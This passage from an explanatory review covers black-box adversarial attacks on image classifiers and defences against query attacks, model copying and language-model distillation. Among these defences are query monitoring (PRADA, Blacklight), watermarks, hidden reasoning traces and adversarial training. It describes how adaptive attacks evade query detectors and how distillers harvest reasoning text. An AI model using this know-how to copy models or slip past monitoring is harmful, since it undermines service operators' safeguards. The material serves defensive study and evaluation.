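The guarantee holds only if, in every round, the surrogate matches the target on all its training data by the required margin and the white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in the shrinking search area. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check both conditions in practice and meet them by choosing a suitable surrogate and training it well.

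That can't always be true, because the target may have no adversarial example within δ of the photograph. In that case its answer within that distance is always "cat", and the proof implies that one of the assumptions must eventually fail. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that every model can be fooled. A failed attack doesn't show that the target is robust either, because the surrogate may have been poorly trained or the white-box attack too weak. Chistyakova and Pautov want a way to prove that a model is not robust, for example to check it against future safety standards, but any adversarial example proves that, however the attacker found it. When its conditions hold, the lemma only limits how long the search can take.

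That limit can be as high as about 480 rounds, if t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, as in the experiments, and ε and γ have invented values of 0.1 and 100. The ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries per picture, and the first training set used 300 of them. The attack succeeded on all 100 pictures against each of two targets, both with labels alone and with scores. This is evidence that the method works in practice, but it doesn't test the guarantee. In three of these four tests, the average ℓ∞ change was between 0.144 and 0.165, so those tests can't have kept to the stated limit of 0.125.

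The changes were still smaller on average, measured by the ℓ∞ norm, than those made by the other attacks. But none of those attacks used a surrogate, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one between ODS-RGF and Square Attack.

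## Defences against query attacks and surrogate training

The company that runs the image classifier can defend it at four points: the answers it returns, the queries it accepts, the copies other people make, and the model itself.

| Defence | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it doesn't affect | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning less | Query attacks that use scores, parameter recovery | Label-only attacks, transfer from public models | Less information about how sure the model is |
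| Monitoring queries | Attacks that send many similar queries | Transfer without queries | False alarms, stored pictures |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | None, but they can identify a copy afterwards | All | Sometimes a few wrong answers |
| Adversarial training | Any attack that makes small changes | Copying the model | Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures |

### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return only the top label. In the NES tests, targeted attacks needed more than 200 times as many queries under this restriction. Label-only methods have since improved. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the label-only DPAttack needed a median of only 25 more queries than Square Attack, which uses scores.

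Hiding scores also increases the number of queries needed to recover a model's parameters, by a factor of about 20 for a linear classifier of digits. It hinders surrogate training less. Jacobian-based augmentation never used scores, and a knockoff trained only on top labels still reached 76% of its target's accuracy.

Some honest customers need confidence scores. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a doctor, for example, has to know which scans are uncertain. Rounding the scores is a compromise that stops some attacks. If the service rounds to two decimal places, ZOO's tiny test steps usually leave the returned score unchanged, so the attacker estimates a slope of zero. This is a form of gradient masking. Square Attack makes much larger changes, which can move a score by several hundredths, enough to show after rounding.

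The company can also falsify the scores slightly. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a defence that alters the logits to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction. The defence preserves accuracy on ordinary pictures and improves calibration, so the confidence values more closely match the model's real chance of being right.

However, an attacker can ignore the scores. If the top label stays the same, a label-only attack works as before, so rounding or altering the scores can't protect a model better than hiding them would.

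Defences that randomise the picture or the model's internal values can also change the label, so they can interfere with label-only attacks. They reduce accuracy somewhat, and an attacker who makes enough queries can average out the noise, as GenAttack did. Fixed preprocessing, such as resizing, is a weaker defence. In work that Djilani and colleagues review, it made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcame it.

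### PRADA and stateful detection

Most query attacks and some copying methods send inputs that ordinary customers would not. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and three co-authors published in 2019, uses this difference to detect surrogate training. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when they depart too far from that shape, based on a statistical test.

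Jacobian-based augmentation produces a very different pattern, with thousands of distances close to the same value. With a step of 0.1, each new 28-by-28 digit lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the digit it came from, or slightly less after clipping. An attacker who sends real photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, is much harder for PRADA to detect. An honest customer with unusual pictures, such as product photographs from a single studio, might trigger a false alarm.

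Stateful detection tries to catch query attacks. The service stores earlier queries and compares each new one with them, because an attacker adjusting a photograph of a cat sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures. The original version, from 2019, reduced each picture to a short list of numbers and looked for close matches within the same account. A later system, Blacklight, divides each picture into small pieces and computes a hash, a short code, for each piece. Two pictures that share many codes are probably versions of the same one. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, which matters because attackers can use many, as the distillation campaigns against Claude did.

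Similarity checks should also catch some attempts to copy a model. In each round of *MAZE*, 1,280 of the 2,048 queries are tiny variations on pictures the attacker has just sent. Parameter recovery relies on binary searches, which send long series of almost identical inputs.

Similar queries can also be innocent, as when a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore also check how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another. In a Square Attack, the confidence in "tabby cat" might go 0.90, 0.86, 0.87, 0.81, 0.83, 0.77, drifting down as the attack keeps its successful changes. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for a camera's frames to vary independently, which seems optimistic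 because light and movement also change gradually from frame to frame. The company can use this check even if it returns only labels, because it sees its own model's scores.

The combined method detected sequences from four attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with a true positive rate of up to 100%. Its false positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. At a 6% rate, a service that received ten attacks and 10,000 innocent series of similar queries would still raise about 600 false alarms. Automatic bans would then mostly affect honest customers, so it is better to respond to an alarm by slowing the account down or sending it for review.

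Attackers can weaken a detector by adapting to it, and Lee and colleagues found that Blacklight is vulnerable in this way. Their own method withstood one existing adaptive attack, which is encouraging but doesn't show how it would perform against an attack designed for it.

Attacks that combine queries with surrogates are a more basic problem for detectors that compare queries. BASES fooled three classifiers with an average of one to three queries, so a detector would have almost nothing to compare. An attacker who transfers an adversarial example from a public model sends no queries beforehand, so there is no series to detect.

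### Watermarks and fingerprints

A company that can't stop people from copying its model may still be able to recognise a copy by its watermark, a signal the company deliberately adds to the model. One way to watermark a classifier is to train it to give secret, arbitrary labels to 100 strange pictures. With 1,000 classes, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each label. Its chance of matching ten or more would be less than one in a quadrillion, so a suspect model that did so would almost certainly derive from the original.

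A watermark trained into the model works well against someone who steals the parameters, but a surrogate trained on ordinary queries may never learn its secret labels. In 2019, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues proposed putting the watermark in the answers instead. Their system, DAWN, returns wrong labels for a small share of queries, less than 0.5% in their example, and records which ones. A surrogate trained on the answers learns these mistakes. Honest customers also receive a few deliberately wrong answers.

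A fingerprint uses quirks that the model already has, so it doesn't change the model's answers. For example, the company can look for adversarial examples that fool its own model and copies of it, but not models trained independently. If these examples also fool a suspect model, that model is probably a copy. This method relies on transfer, the same property that makes surrogates useful to attackers.

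Watermarks and fingerprints do not prevent copying or stop an attacker from using the copy to make adversarial examples. The company also needs access to the suspect model to test it, and an attacker may keep a surrogate private. These methods are therefore more useful against a competitor who sells a copy than against someone who needs one only for an attack.

For language models, the watermark can be a statistical pattern in the text, such as a slight preference for certain words, that a model trained on the text may pick up. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the target's reasoning to make it less useful for training. It reports that the same method can embed watermarks that are reliably detectable with essentially no false alarms.

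### The October 2026 benchmark of extraction defences

Tests of such defences usually differ in their models, data and number of queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model and ten defences under the same conditions. In the defence tests, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and the surrogates started from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each attack was limited to 1,000 queries and received only text in return.

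The results varied because the attacks differ in how they choose queries and train the surrogate. For example, SeqKD sends queries from a fixed pool and trains the surrogate directly on the answers. SODA uses the same pool but trains the surrogate to prefer the target's answers to its own. QEDKS makes new queries from templates and follow-up questions.

| Purpose of the defence | Result |
| --- | --- |
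| Detect extraction queries | Two detectors recognised QEDKS, but could hardly tell SeqKD from ordinary use |
| Make answers less useful for training | One method hindered QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA, one had mixed effects, and Trace Rewriting caused modest losses more consistently |
| Leave a signal in the copy | One signal was clearest with QEDKS, one often left no trace, and one could move in the wrong direction |
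| Recognise a copy from its answers to test questions | Worked for QEDKS, but not reliably for SeqKD or SODA |

SeqKD, the simplest attack, was among the hardest to defend against because its queries come from sources such as real conversations and exam questions, so they look like ordinary use. Testing a defence only against QEDKS would have made it seem much more effective than it was.

The benchmark tested Trace Rewriting only as a way to make answers less useful, so its results don't contradict the watermarking claim by Ma and colleagues. The budget of 1,000 queries is also much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic described, the smallest of which involved over 150,000 exchanges. A signal that is too faint to detect in 1,000 answers might be detectable in millions.

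Attackers who altered the protected answers before training weakened some of the signals, but their surrogates resembled the target less. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) found that surrogates trained to account for a defence recovered substantially more mathematical ability than standard tests suggested. Tests against attackers who don't adapt are therefore likely to overstate the protection.

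### Restricting access to a language model's reasoning

AI companies have recently concentrated on hiding the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026), Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

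The figure therefore covers reasoning text, not final answers, and it doesn't measure how good the resulting copies are. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers now go undetected.

Xu Chao's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes Anthropic's three layers of defence against distillation. The first restricts who can access Claude's reasoning and stops new API accounts from editing the record of Claude's earlier context. The second uses classifiers to block extraction attempts. The third makes repeated attempts more expensive through tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

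Xu also reports a test of how much access to a model's full reasoning helps someone copy it. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning thus lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points, but the copy still solved most of the problems.

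The measures also affect honest customers. Some developers have to update their software, and customers still pay for harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic says the classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. It says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). These rates are for attacks OpenAI chose, whereas Anthropic's figure concerns text extracted by actual distillers, so the two are not comparable. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong during a long task. A summary of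 the reasoning may leave out the first sign of a problem.

### Adversarial training

The defences so far make the model harder to study or copy. Adversarial training instead aims to make adversarial examples rarer. At each training step, the developers attack the current model, usually with PGD, and train it to label the altered pictures correctly.

The linear "cat" model from the white-box section shows how adversarial training can help. The model has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower its score by up to 0.96. If adversarial training sets two-thirds of the weights to zero and keeps the 1,024 that carry the most information, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.32. Removing the weights might also reduce a cat picture's ordinary score from 0.5 to 0.4, but the picture is now safe from every attack within the budget because 0.4 is more than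 0.32.

The discarded weights also helped the model classify some pictures correctly. Another cat picture might have had a score of 0.1, with the inputs the model now ignores contributing 0.15. Its new score is −0.05, so the model misclassifies it even without an attack.

Adversarial training also causes a loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures in real networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists an accuracy of about 64% on ordinary ImageNet pictures for one adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with about 77% for a conventionally trained one. Larger models and more varied training data reduce the loss but do not seem to eliminate it, although Djilani and colleagues suggest that such methods now do. The best defended model they tested, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, reaches about 79% on ordinary pictures, while a conventionally trained Swin-L reaches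 about 86%.

Training also takes much longer. With seven PGD steps per batch, each update requires about eight gradient computations instead of one. One-step attacks require less computation, but training on them can lead to gradient masking, as in the MNIST tests described earlier.

Ensemble adversarial training reduces this risk by adding adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. Because these examples come from other models, the model in training can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. A model trained this way can still be vulnerable to attacks made directly on it, as GenAttack showed.

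### Black-box attacks on robust models

Most black-box attacks are tested on undefended models. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 of them on two ResNet-50 networks, one conventionally trained and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then attacked nine defended models, although they report eight defences in the abstract. The table shows success rates for three of the strongest attacks. TREMBA, a hybrid attack, trains a generator on surrogates and then queries the target to search for the generator input that best fools it.

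| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The 79.0% for Square Attack is uncertain, because the paper also appears to report it for a budget of 16/255. The other results leave little doubt that simple adversarial training defeats most of these attacks at 4/255. Quadrupling the query limits for BASES and TREMBA didn't close the gap. At 16/255, only Square Attack, TREMBA and the label-only SignFlip succeeded more than 20% of the time against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

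The defended models still have many adversarial examples. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.8% of pictures and the Swin-L on 26.0%. The black-box attacks failed to find most of these adversarial examples, but a better attack might. For example, the study didn't include DPAttack, which succeeded on 48.5% of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet model in a separate test.

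White-box tests predicted black-box robustness fairly well. The one notable exception was the model ranked second against AutoAttack, which combines a robust network with a conventionally trained one. (This is different from ensemble adversarial training.) Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its conventional network shares the weaknesses of the attackers' conventional surrogates.

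### Surrogates that match the defence

The attacks in the table used conventionally trained surrogates, except for Square Attack, which uses none. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer and hybrid attacks with adversarially trained surrogates, and the choice of surrogate affected the results for BASES considerably.

| Target | Conventional surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- |
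| Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates, even across architectures, which fits Demontis and colleagues' account of transfer. Developers who publish robust models therefore also give attackers better surrogates. But 12.6% is still low, and the attacker had an unusually good match, because one surrogate was a smaller Swin model that the target's own developers had trained with the same kind of defence.

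These results may seem to conflict with the ensemble-scaling study, which reports that adding surrogates also helped against defended models. Both can be right, since a success rate can rise with every added surrogate and still be low. The experiments also differ in ways that favour the large ensembles:

- **Surrogates.** The scaling study used up to 64 models, while BASES had ten in the conventional test. Size alone may not help much if all the surrogates lack the target's kind of training. In the BASES test, changing the type of surrogate raised success against Swin-L tenfold.
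- **Budgets.** The scaling study's main tests allowed changes of 8/255, and its best results on GPT-4o needed 16/255. Djilani and colleagues mostly used 4/255. Budget can't explain everything, because most of their attacks remained weak at 16/255.
- **Baselines.** Djilani and colleagues count a success only when the attack changes the model's answer. If a study counts every wrong label, a defended model's ordinary mistakes can look like successful attacks, as probably happened in the February 2026 benchmark.

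A fair test would attack the same defended models with 4, 16 and 64 surrogates, some of them adversarially trained, at a budget of 4/255. It would also report how often each model is wrong before the attack.
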